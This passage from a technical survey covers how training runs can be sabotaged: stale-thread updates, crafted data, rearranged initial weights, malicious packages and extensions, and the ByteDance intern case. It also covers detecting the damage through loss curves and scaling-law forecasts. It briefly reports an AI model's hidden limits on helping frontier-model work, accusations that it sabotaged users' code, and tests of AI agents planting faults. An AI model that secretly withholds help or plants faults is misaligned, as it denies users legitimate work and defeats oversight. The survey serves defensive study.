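Longer delays reduce the largest stable learning rate. If every gradient is D steps old, SGD on the one-parameter loss ½hθ² is stable only when

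ηh < 2 sin(π/(4D + 2))

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.15 with a delay of ten.

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed how someone who controls a server's operating system could exploit such delays. The paper assumes that training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor where the operating system cannot read or alter the program's memory, but it still decides when each thread runs.

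The simplest attack by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues pauses a thread early in training, while the learning rate is 0.1, and resumes it after the schedule has lowered the other threads' rate to 0.001. The resumed thread still uses 0.1, so its update is about a hundred times too large. The researchers applied such updates to a ResNet-18 that had reached over 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each update lowered its accuracy, and it usually took several to make the model diverge completely.

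In the other method, N threads all compute a gradient at the same θ and then apply their updates one after another, so it doesn't need an outdated learning rate. On the one-parameter loss, this is equivalent to multiplying a single update by N, so at ηh = 0.1 the error grows with more than 20 threads.

Applying many stale updates works poorly on a converged model, because its true gradient is almost zero and the batch errors point in different directions. The sum of N such errors grows only with √N. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that these updates left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, so they waited for threads that happened to draw too many examples of one class. The gradients from such batches share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to N. The experiments used up to 1,000 paused threads, and the more lopsided the batches were, the fewer threads it took to ruin the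 model.

The accuracy tests applied the harmful updates directly, without pausing protected threads. A separate prototype on Intel hardware showed that an operating system could pause and release threads as the attack requires, but the prototype did not train a working model.

The damage also fades if normal training continues, so the delayed updates have to come just before the run ends. Waiting for all threads at the end of each epoch or storing the learning rate on a central server stops the attack that relies on an old learning rate, but neither measure stops the attack that uses stale gradients. Byzantine defences are also unsuitable because they assume that only a limited number of workers misbehave, while an operating system can delay all of them.

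Synchronous training, in which the server waits for every gradient before each update, prevents both attacks. Pausing a worker then delays the whole run but does not corrupt the parameters.

### Data that reproduce a malicious gradient

A contributor who can submit only data, not gradients, has less freedom. Bouaziz and colleagues asked how much damage such a contributor could still do. At each step, their attacker calculates a malicious gradient, as a Byzantine worker would, then adjusts the pixels of some images until the model's gradient on them is as close as possible to the malicious one. Training on those images then produces the harmful gradient without any change to the optimizer.

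A close match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than most networks have parameters, and the pixels must stay within the valid range. The crafted images are therefore weaker than false gradients. Even so, when they made up 1 per cent of each batch and imitated the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, three of four runs using SGD with plain averaging diverged. At 5 per cent, they also got past MultiKrum and sharply reduced accuracy.

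Under Adam, the crafted images only slowed training and lowered the final accuracy:

| Crafted share of each batch | Epoch of best accuracy | Best accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 67.1 |
| 1% | 5–6 | 66.3–66.4 |
| 10% | 10–19 | 63.6–65.7 |
| 20% | 17–34 | 61.2–62.5 |

The ranges cover three malicious gradients that the images were made to imitate. False gradients sent directly had reduced the model trained with Adam to guessing at 1 per cent, so the difficulty of making an image that produces the right gradient weakened the attack considerably. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that training held up better with Adam than with SGD because Adam normalises the gradient, which prevents abrupt divergence.

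The attacker needs the model's exact parameters at every step and enough time to craft new images before the next step. This is plausible in an open collaboration that publishes each version of the model, but much less plausible in a company's private run, where an outsider usually places data in the training set once, before training starts. The attack also weakened when the crafted images had to resemble real ones, and stopping training at the best validation result limited the harm.

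### Hostile initial weights

An attacker can sabotage training before the first update. In *Adversarial Initialization*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues considered a compromised library that draws the usual random weights and then rearranges them. This only moves the values to different positions, so their mean and variance stay the same.

The attack exploits the ReLU. Two successive layers compute

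y = ReLU(B · ReLU(Ax + a) + b)

where A and B are weight matrices, a and b are constants added by each layer, and the inputs x are positive. The altered library gathers the smallest weights of A, which are mostly negative, into certain rows. The corresponding units then receive negative sums and output zero. It fills the columns of B that multiply the remaining active units with small weights, so most units in the next layer output zero as well. A ReLU passes back no gradient when its output is zero, so the optimizer has nothing with which to repair the affected weights.

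Such an arrangement would rarely arise by chance. For a 4 × 4 matrix, the probability that the eight smallest weights all land in the top two rows is 1 in 12,870, and it shrinks extremely fast as the matrix grows.

Blocking every unit would stop learning completely and alert the owner, so Grosse and colleagues studied versions that leave some units working. They trained 50 networks with different seeds in each test. On two sets of small greyscale images and on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack was around 50 per cent. On small tables of credit and spam data, training took two to ten times as long, but most networks reached their normal accuracy. The damage was hard to control, and with one version of the attack, fully connected networks either failed completely or recovered but learned more slowly.

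The loss still fell plausibly, as it would for a network too small for its task. Grosse and colleagues found that a picture of the weight matrices makes the rearrangement obvious. They also say that shuffling the weights undoes it. This follows from the method, which only changes the positions of ordinary random numbers. The shuffle has to happen before training, because shuffling afterwards would destroy what the network had learned.

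All the tests used small networks with ReLUs. Many newer networks have skip connections or activation functions that still pass some gradient for negative inputs, either of which should make the attack less effective.

### Access and damage

| Method | What the saboteur controls | What the saboteur must know | Reported damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False gradients | 1% of the gradients at every step | Current parameters, similar data | Accuracy at guessing level under plain averaging |
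| Dishonest server in secure computation | One server | Type of model, similar data | 12 points lost by a linear classifier |
| Hostile data order | Data loader or storage | Nothing in advance | 11–24 points lost by image classifiers, or accuracy near guessing if examples change batches |
| Paused threads | Operating system | Learning-rate schedule and end of the run; for stale gradients, also the batch labels | Converged model ruined by a few updates |
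| Crafted data | 1% or more of every batch | Current parameters, similar data | Three of four SGD runs diverged; Adam slowed |
| Hostile initial weights | Initialisation code, once | Layer sizes | Best accuracy around 50%, or training 2–10 times longer |

The damage figures come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the access requirements are easier to compare. A saboteur who uses hostile initial weights has to get altered code into the victim's library, but only needs to intervene once and doesn't need to know the data. Crafting data requires no access to the victim's machines, but it requires the most information, because the attacker must track the model's parameters throughout the run.

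Robust aggregation helps only when most of the gradients are sound. Maliciously chosen initial weights affect every worker equally, and so does a maliciously chosen data order if one loader supplies all the workers. The workers then compute correct gradients that agree with one another, so there are no outliers for the aggregation rule to reject.

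## How altered code gets into a training run, and the reported cases

To alter an optimizer, an attacker has to get code into the victim's training program. An insider can edit a team's shared files, and an outsider can compromise a package the team installs. Some training software also accepts third-party extensions, which can change gradients in memory.

### Insiders and shared files

Most of the code in a training run comes from outside the team. When the team's training script calls AdamW, for example, it runs code from the installed PyTorch library. Colleagues may review every change to the script, but few people reread the library files on each machine. An insider who can write to those files can therefore change the optimizer without changing any code the team reviews. If the team copies that machine's software environment to other machines, they will run the altered optimizer too.

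Letting people keep access they no longer need adds to the risk. *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 星島頭條, reports a criminal case against an engineer in Beijing. In September 2024 he logged in to a server cluster that his department had told staff to stop using about a month earlier. His old account still had full administrator rights, and he used it to delete 89 terabytes of another department's files, including training data and models. The deletion ran for 17 hours before system staff stopped it.

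The engineer said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors said he wanted the storage space for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's computers. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal. The deletion stopped model training, but it was not optimizer sabotage. Missing files are far easier to notice than altered updates, because a run with altered updates can still seem to work.

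### Compromised packages

An outsider can reach the same files through software that the victim installs voluntarily. Rahaman and colleagues list several ways. An attacker can publish a package with a name similar to that of a popular one and advertise it as a way to speed up training. In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker gives a public package the same name as one the victim normally gets from a private source, and the installer fetches the wrong one. Some model files can also run code when a program loads them, so a downloaded model can carry the attack.

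In December 2022, a dependency confusion attack affected people who installed PyTorch's daily test builds on Linux. An attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, and installers chose it over PyTorch's own package of the same name. According to the PyTorch maintainers, the false package collected files from users' machines and sent them to an outside server.

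Rahaman and colleagues cite two other precedents: the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, and the compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call language models from different companies. The XZ backdoor targeted remote logins, and LiteLLM is mainly for using already trained models. These cases show that attackers can get code onto developers' machines, but not that anyone has used a package to damage training.

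*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory attack in which the attacker distributes a training tool that secretly stores private training data in the finished model. At the start of training, the tool writes the data into selected parameters. It then blocks the optimizer from changing them, while the rest of the model learns normally and keeps its accuracy. The attack is designed to steal data, but it works by controlling which updates take effect, and a saboteur could misuse the same control.

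Kim and colleagues hid this code in a utility module and asked people to use it. They report that 93.3 per cent of participants failed to detect the malicious part. The study tested one piece of code on one group of people, so this is not a general rate for code review, but it suggests that users of a convenient training tool may not read it closely. In this scenario, the attacker needs no further access once the victim has installed the tool.

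### What a runtime extension can reach

A runtime is the software that runs a model's calculations on a particular kind of chip. Runtime developers let other companies add extensions because no single project can support every chip. A model's data, weights and gradients are held in arrays of numbers called tensors. For speed, an extension often works directly on these tensors instead of on copies, so it can have access to the numbers the optimizer is about to use.

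Rahaman and colleagues compared the access that three systems give to outside code:

| System | How outside code connects | What it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ONNX Runtime (training) | Registers as a graph optimizer | Gradients and weights, after the backward pass and before the update |
| PyTorch | Runs in the same program and attaches hooks | Tensors with hooks attached, including gradients |
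| TensorRT | Supplies a plugin for one operation | That operation's declared inputs, when a finished model is in use |

A graph optimizer rearranges a model's calculations to make them run faster, and is separate from the optimizer that updates the parameters. In ONNX Runtime, the training software lists the accumulated gradients as named outputs of the calculation, so a registered graph optimizer can find and change them. Rahaman and colleagues built their sabotage tool as a graph optimizer of this kind.

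PyTorch gives a backend extension no such overview. Code in the same program can instead attach hooks, functions that PyTorch calls when it computes a particular gradient. Python also lets an imported package replace another package's functions while the program runs, so a malicious package could replace PyTorch's optimizer. Rahaman and colleagues therefore understate the exposure when they describe hooks as the only way to get equivalent information.

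Gradient clipping would limit gradients that a hook enlarged, because hooks normally run before clipping, but it would not limit the updates from a replaced optimizer.

TensorRT runs models that have already finished training, so altered code in it cannot reach the optimizer. A malicious plugin could corrupt a model's outputs but would leave the stored parameters intact.

None of five malware scanners flagged the extension. This is weak evidence that such code is hard to detect, since Rahaman and colleagues had just written it and the scanners' public rules did not cover attacks on machine-learning runtimes. Sabotage also needs no outside communication, so monitoring network traffic would not expose it. A valid signature on the package would only identify its publisher. Rahaman and colleagues installed the extension on their own systems, so their work shows that this route exists but not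 that anyone has used it against a real victim.

### What ByteDance confirmed

The best-known accusation of sabotage during training concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. On 18 October 2024, messages spread on WeChat claiming that an intern had inserted destructive code into a large company's model training. According to TechNode reporter Jessie Wu, the messages claimed that the code had affected over 8,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in training, and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

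ByteDance responded the next day that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to Futurism's English translation. The company said it had dismissed him in August and informed his university. It denied any effect on its commercial projects, online services or large models, and called the figures for GPUs and losses greatly exaggerated.

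ByteDance did not publish its own estimate of the loss, as Lv notes in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The *Fortune* headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, presents the rumoured $10 million in damage as fact, but the article attributes the figure to social media posts and reports the company's denial.

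Wu cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern had exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to put harmful code into shared models. In *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, Wang and Jin describe an internal memo of 5 November 2024 in which ByteDance alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July. The company said his motive was dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance did not specify a change to an optimizer in any of these public statements.

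### The lawsuit and the intern's account

Later that month, ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing's Haidian district. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* calls such a large claim against an intern unusual. In December, while the case was pending, an image-generation paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*.

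The court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Accounts differ on whether the 500,000 yuan award included Tian's intern pay. Phoenix and IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which summarises a Bloomberg interview, describe the loss of all his intern pay as a penalty on top of the 500,000 yuan. Tian said the 500,000 yuan equalled his three years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs. The court's ruling is not public, so its reasoning and its findings about the code are unknown. A finding that Tian broke his contract does not show which of the technical accusations are true.

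Tian gave his version in a podcast released on 12 October 2026, shortly after news that his start-up had raised nearly $30 million. 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) presents it alongside the company's notices and his former colleagues' allegations. Tian admitted entering another intern's program about five times in about ten days and using code he had asked GPT to write to stop it or make it hang. He said this intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He called his response wrong and immature.

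He denied "poisoning" any model, touching anyone else's experiments, being short of GPUs, or trying to blame another person. *双面田柯宇* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that after his dismissal he had publicly blamed another intern for the training problems.

### What his former colleagues allege

In October 2024, anonymous writers who claimed to be former colleagues had already made much broader accusations. In the English version of their posts in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, they said Tian had attacked the cluster for at least two months and harmed nearly 30 employees. They accused him of changing PyTorch's random seeds and optimizer code, altering data loaders and colleagues' model weights, and randomly terminating jobs running on several machines.

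A longer account appeared online after the podcast, with names attached. The three versions disagree on almost every point that matters for judging the sabotage:

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period in 2024 | June and July | About ten days | March to the end of July |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or hanging a program | Altering the optimizer, clipping, data sampling and weights; stopping processes |
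| Target | A research project | One intern's program | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Motive | Dissatisfaction with resource allocation | Retaliation for mistreatment of colleagues | Competition for computing power |

According to the former colleagues, the trouble began in March with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Its training depended on a pretrained text model called T5. The colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to T5's weights and disguised the change, while Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that he altered T5's stored output. In both accounts, the corruption affected the inputs to LlamaGen's model, not its optimizer. Training recovered after a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of T5's weights.

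The colleagues say that from May the main target was Goku, a much larger video-generation project. Its training first failed every day or two, then could hardly run for two or three hours at a time, and later had frequent loss spikes. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs around the clock. Tian allegedly joined the meetings about the faults and used what he heard to adjust his code.

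According to this account, team members found altered PyTorch code on one machine on 30 July. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had accessed it. Tian said he had only wanted to study the code. The next day, a colleague found suspicious files in Tian's personal directory, including raw_adamw.py and clip_grad.py.

According to 虎嗅网, the first file made AdamW sometimes add the gradient-based step instead of subtracting it, but only on some of the processes. The second replaced the gradient-clipping function with one that enlarged gradients but reported an ordinary norm to the monitoring system. Other files allegedly made processes skip communication with the rest of the cluster, which left hundreds of GPUs idle, or replaced invalid numbers with zeros so that a broken model kept training.

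These are the most specific public claims that someone sabotaged an optimizer in a company's training run, but they come from one side of the dispute. The Phoenix journalists checked the profiles of three named witnesses and found that they had worked at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. The profiles support the witnesses' claim to have been there but do not verify the files or show that each file ran. By mid-October 2026, Tian had not responded to the technical details, and no court had made a public finding on them.

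Tian's stated motive also does not explain the files, if his colleagues' account of them is accurate. Stopping a job frees its GPUs for other people, which fits that motive, but code that secretly spoils a job leaves them occupied. Nobody has tested the evidence for the colleagues' account in public.

### Could the alleged changes have caused the failures?

We can check part of the account against the update rules. Suppose several machines each hold a full copy of the model, average their gradients and apply the same update. If one machine reverses an update of size u, its copy ends up 2u away from the others. The machines exchange gradients, not parameters, so later updates do not close the gap.

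Call the gap δ and take the loss ½hθ², where θ is the value on the unaltered machines. The average gradient is then

h(θ + δ/W)

and it reaches zero at θ = −δ/W instead of θ = 0. With 100 machines and ten reversed updates of 0.001 in the same direction, δ is 0.02 and the unaltered copies settle 0.0002 away from the minimum. An error of this size would hardly matter. Weight decay would also shrink the gap, but slowly.

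A few reversals on one machine are therefore unlikely to explain the collapse of a whole run. Many reversals could raise the loss of that machine's copy of the model until it produced very large gradients and passed them to the other machines. This would fit 虎嗅网's description of one machine in about a hundred that produced exploding values and then passed its tests when run alone, but so would a hardware fault.

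Restarting the run would usually load the same checkpoint on every machine and remove the gap between them, so the fault would seem to vanish and then slowly return. Some large projects divide the parameters among machines instead of copying them, so a reversed update would damage the only copy of those parameters. A restart would not repair the damage if the checkpoint already contained it.

If the alleged clipping file enlarged every gradient by the same factor from the start of training, it would have done little harm, because AdamW cancels a constant factor. Enlarging gradients intermittently would have been more disruptive. The published descriptions are not detailed enough to distinguish these cases.

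The altered code found on 30 July was in PyTorch's distributed sampler, which divides the training data among processes. Normally all processes shuffle the dataset with the same seed, so they get the same order and each takes a different part of it. The colleagues say the altered version seeded the shuffle from the clock, so each process got a different order.

Each process would then still train on a random sample, but the samples would overlap. With W processes, the probability that none of them picks a particular example during an epoch is

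(1 − 1/W)ᵂ

which is about 37 per cent when W is large. Another 26 per cent of the examples would appear at least twice. 虎嗅网 reports that the model trained on some examples dozens of times, but within one epoch this change could not plausibly do that. Fewer than one example in a million would appear even ten times.

The gradients would also remain correct on average, unlike in Shumailov and colleagues' attacks, which supply the data in a deliberately harmful order. The altered sampler would probably do limited damage to accuracy. Its main effect would be to stop engineers from repeating a failed run with the same data, making faults much harder to find.

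The alleged changes could disrupt training, but some could not have caused the reported failures on their own. Skipped communication and terminated processes explain the interruptions more directly than a changed optimizer does. Loss spikes are even weaker evidence of sabotage, since Adam can produce them without any interference.

### AI coding assistants

Developers increasingly let AI assistants write and edit training code, so an assistant could in principle introduce the same faults as a human insider. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed limits on the model's help with developing frontier language models. Users could not see when these limits applied. Anthropic withdrew the policy within days and apologised. In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. Anthropic denied this and blamed excessive caution.

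Giving a developer weaker help is different from altering an optimizer. The hidden limits could have wasted people's time, but they are not evidence of changed gradients or updates, and the November accusations alone do not establish such changes. A convincing case would need the code that Claude wrote, a comparison run showing that the code harmed training, and some reason to rule out an honest mistake, because a programmer or an assistant can reverse a sign by accident. Hidden restrictions make such disputes harder to settle, since the user cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from a policy or an error.

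Researchers also run controlled tests in which AI agents try to plant faults in research code while human reviewers or other models try to find them.

### Sabotage as a deterrent between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states could deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. The options they consider range from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking data centres.

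Covert optimizer sabotage fits this plan badly because it works best when nobody suspects it. A threat can make a rival government slow down only if that government knows about the threat and expects it to work. If the attacker reveals the sabotage, the victim can look for the altered code and restart from an earlier checkpoint. A state might also mistake an ordinary loss spike for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

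Supporters can answer that a state could also threaten to destroy another country's data centres, which the other country could not restore from a checkpoint. But an open attack would carry a much greater risk of war than a hidden change to training code.

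## What the loss curve can and cannot reveal

Updates that damage a model raise its loss above what it would otherwise have been, so the loss curve is the obvious place to look for sabotage. However, the curve is little help in identifying the cause, because poor settings, bad data and faulty hardware produce the same shapes. Recognizing that the loss is too high also requires knowing what it should have been.

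### Traces of interference and their innocent causes

| Interference | Usual trace | Innocent causes of a similar trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinking the updates | Shallower slope, sometimes after a brief dip | Learning rate too low or lowered too early; repetitive data |
| Enlarging the updates | Spikes or oscillation, then recovery or divergence | Learning rate too high; Adam's slow denominator; an unusual batch; a numerical fault |
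| Reversing some updates | Shallower slope and a higher plateau; a climb if most are reversed | A sign error in new code; wrong labels |
| Adding gradient noise | Early plateau, or an upward drift if the noise starts late | Small batches; low-precision arithmetic; a model too small for the task |
| Serving examples in a hostile order | Waves in the training loss, or a good training loss with a poor validation loss | Badly shuffled data; overfitting |

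The loss dips in the first row because smaller updates lower the noise floor. Suppose a loss has a direction of curvature 1 that is already at its noise floor (with σ = 1) and a noiseless direction of curvature 0.01 that still contributes 0.08. At a learning rate of 0.1, the total loss is 0.106. After 100 more steps, a normal run reaches 0.092, but a run with tenfold smaller updates reaches 0.084. After 1,000 steps, the normal run is at 0.037 and the sabotaged run is at 0.068. An ordinary cut in the learning rate has the same effect, so a sudden improvement does not prove that training is healthy.

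Silent data corruption, in which hardware miscalculates without reporting an error, is the closest accidental counterpart to gradient tampering. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated it by flipping bits inside the matrix multiplications of language models trained with AdamW. Some faults caused small loss spikes that disappeared immediately, and the researchers concluded that such spikes cannot be told apart from normal training.

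They also varied how often one damaging fault struck a 60-million-parameter model during its first 1,000 steps:

| Steps with a fault | Loss on held-out text (mean and spread over ten seeds) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 |

The damage from one fault per thousand steps is indistinguishable from seed variation, but at one per hundred it is several times larger than the spread of the clean runs.

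A fault can also flatten the curve without raising the loss. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off gradient clipping, a single corrupted gradient made Adam's average of squared gradients infinite. Adam then divided every later step by infinity, and training stalled. Clipping prevented this, but if the gradient norm is infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by zero. The batch then contributes nothing to the update, and only momentum from earlier batches moves the parameters. Frequent faults of this kind would slow a run much as shrunken updates do.

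Real hardware faults can leave no visible trace in the loss curve. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's hardware tests and trained the same model on each. The pretraining loss was nearly identical to the loss on a healthy machine every time, although the parameters gradually drifted away from those of the healthy machine. But these faults did little damage, since the norm of the gradient error at any single step was at most 5.1 per cent of the true gradient's norm.

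Fine-tuning on the same machines had worse results. On one question-answering task, the loss spiked on several machines. Most of those runs recovered, but one spiked near the end, and the finished model scored zero on the test. A spike that would be harmless in the middle of a run can therefore ruin the model if too few steps remain for it to recover.

### Repeated clean runs

The owner of a small model can build an expected curve by training it several times with different seeds and recording the mean and standard deviation of the loss at each step. Averaging each curve over a window of about 100 steps removes most of the batch noise. The owner should also decide in advance how many points to check, because with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate at each point, 100 checks of a normal run produce one false alarm on average.

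The reference runs need a separately installed, trusted copy of the training software. Otherwise they may contain the same sabotage, and the damaged curve will look normal next to them. An attack set to begin at a fixed late step might not affect short reference runs, but Rahaman and colleagues' trigger depends on the gradient norm relative to its peak, so it could fire in runs of any length.

The loss can vary very little between random seeds. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with and without faults. The faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

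| Parameters | Seeds | Clean loss | Loss with faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 12 | 3.50 ± 0.002 | 3.61 ± 0.037 |
| 350 million | 6 | 3.25 ± 0.001 | 3.37 ± 0.024 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 3.26 ± 0.001 | 3.34 ± 0.005 |

The gap is at least 50 times the clean spread in each row. The researchers compared the final loss with earlier points in the clean runs and estimated that the faults had set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. An owner with these clean runs could have noticed much milder damage, since three standard deviations is only 0.003 to 0.006.

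### Does the damage in *(A)iSpy* hide in seed variation?

Rahaman and colleagues say the accuracy lost to their late gradient noise falls within natural variation between runs, but their results mostly contradict this. The table compares the average drop in accuracy with the standard deviation across clean runs, both in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Average drop | Clean standard deviation | Ratio |
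| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4 |

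In seven of the nine pairs, the drop is at least three times the clean standard deviation. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 77.8 ± 0.1 per cent and attacked accuracy was 76.0 ± 0.3 per cent, so the two groups are far apart. The claim holds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the attack did almost no damage to the CIFAR-10 model.

The paper also cites its small standard deviations as evidence that the attack works reliably whatever the seed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack can stay hidden, because a drop is easier to notice when runs vary little.

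These ratios are rough because each standard deviation comes from only three seeds. If accuracies are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. An owner comparing one suspicious run with three clean ones would need to see accuracy 3.4 measured standard deviations below the clean average to keep the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 8 below to keep it at 1 per cent. The average drop exceeds 3.4 standard deviations in six pairs and 8 in only two. With ten clean runs, the 1 per cent threshold would fall to about 3.

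The test also requires clean runs, which a team training one large model does not have. Such a team can only compare its result with published figures or with runs that used other settings, and its result can easily differ from those by more than two percentage points. For that team, Rahaman and colleagues are right that the damage would be hard to attribute to an attack.

The shape of the loss curve helps only a little in detecting sabotage. Rahaman and colleagues report that accuracy drifted gradually, with no divergence. In the two CIFAR-100 ResNets, the noise began at epoch 172, two epochs after the final cut in the learning rate, so the owner would see almost no normal training at the new rate before the damage started.

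### Forecasting the loss of a large run

A team that can afford only one large run can train many smaller models and extrapolate. Across a family of models, the final loss usually follows a scaling law such as

L(C) = L₀ + A C⁻ᵃ

where C is the amount of computation and L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation. The team fits L₀, A and a to the small runs, then calculates L for the large one.

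An accurate fit can require many training runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a related law to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The small models were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. With only 4 combinations of settings tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate one took 256. This takes less compute than it may seem, because a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

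The forecasts worked over roughly a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, small sampling errors grew. Independent fits agreed well near the data but diverged at larger model sizes because their estimates of L₀ varied widely.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors in the exponent also widen the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. If the exponent a is off by 0.005, the forecast of L − L₀ is off by about 2.3 per cent at 100 times the computation and 4.7 per cent at 10,000 times. The paper recommends testing the fit on model sizes left out of it, and on repeated seeds, before relying on it.

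The most precise figures come from outside language modelling. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data and used it to forecast the loss of five larger ones, which took up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26 per cent on average and by 0.66 per cent at most.

Even errors this small can hide a lot of wasted computation. Suppose L₀ = 1.7, a = 0.15 and the forecast for a large language model is a loss of 2.0. Only 0.3 of that loss depends on computation, so a small change in the total matters a great deal:

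| Excess over the forecast | Final loss | Equivalent share of the computation wasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26% | 2.005 | 11% |
| 0.5% | 2.010 | 20% |
| 0.66% | 2.013 | 25% |

A saboteur could therefore waste a tenth of the budget while keeping the effect on the loss within ordinary forecasting error. Yang and colleagues measured an extra loss of 0.0066 at about half the best learning rate. That would be 0.26 per cent of a loss of 2.5, so a forecast this accurate would probably not reveal that someone had secretly halved the updates from the start.

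For the models that Altenbernd and colleagues trained, seed variation was only 0.03 to 0.06 per cent of the loss. The smallest shortfall that can be noticed in a large run therefore depends mainly on how accurately its loss was forecast, and training more seeds at the same small sizes would help only by improving the fit used for that forecast.

A biased forecast of the loss is worse than an uncertain one, because if it is too high, a sabotaged run could match it exactly. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the widely used Chinchilla scaling law predicted too high a loss at the largest size tested, about a billion parameters.

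Forecasts of test scores are too coarse to reveal sabotage that lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted language models' accuracy with an average error just under 3 points, for training runs that used up to 6.7 times the computation of those used to fit the forecast. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the predictions and reduced the average error over 66 tasks from 3.6 to 2.0 points. Every drop in accuracy in Rahaman and colleagues' main experiments was below 3 points. Their models classified images, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a team should forecast the loss and treat test scores as a secondary check.

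### Comparing the shape of the curve

The final loss is one number, and a run produces thousands of others on the way to it. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that whole loss curves from models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling. If T is the length of a run and x the fraction completed, the rescaled loss is

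ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − L₀) / (L(T) − L₀)

Dividing each run's loss by its own final loss makes every curve end at 1. With a learning rate that decays to zero, the rescaled curves of models of different sizes differed by less than the variation between random seeds for a single model, in some cases for the whole second half of training. The curves can agree this closely because the division cancels much of the random variation that affected the whole run. *Abra* (2026) reports the same agreement for image generators.

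The shape of the loss curve can reveal problems that the final loss does not. When Qiu and colleagues used one fixed learning rate for networks of every width instead of scaling it properly, the curves stopped matching, even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical.

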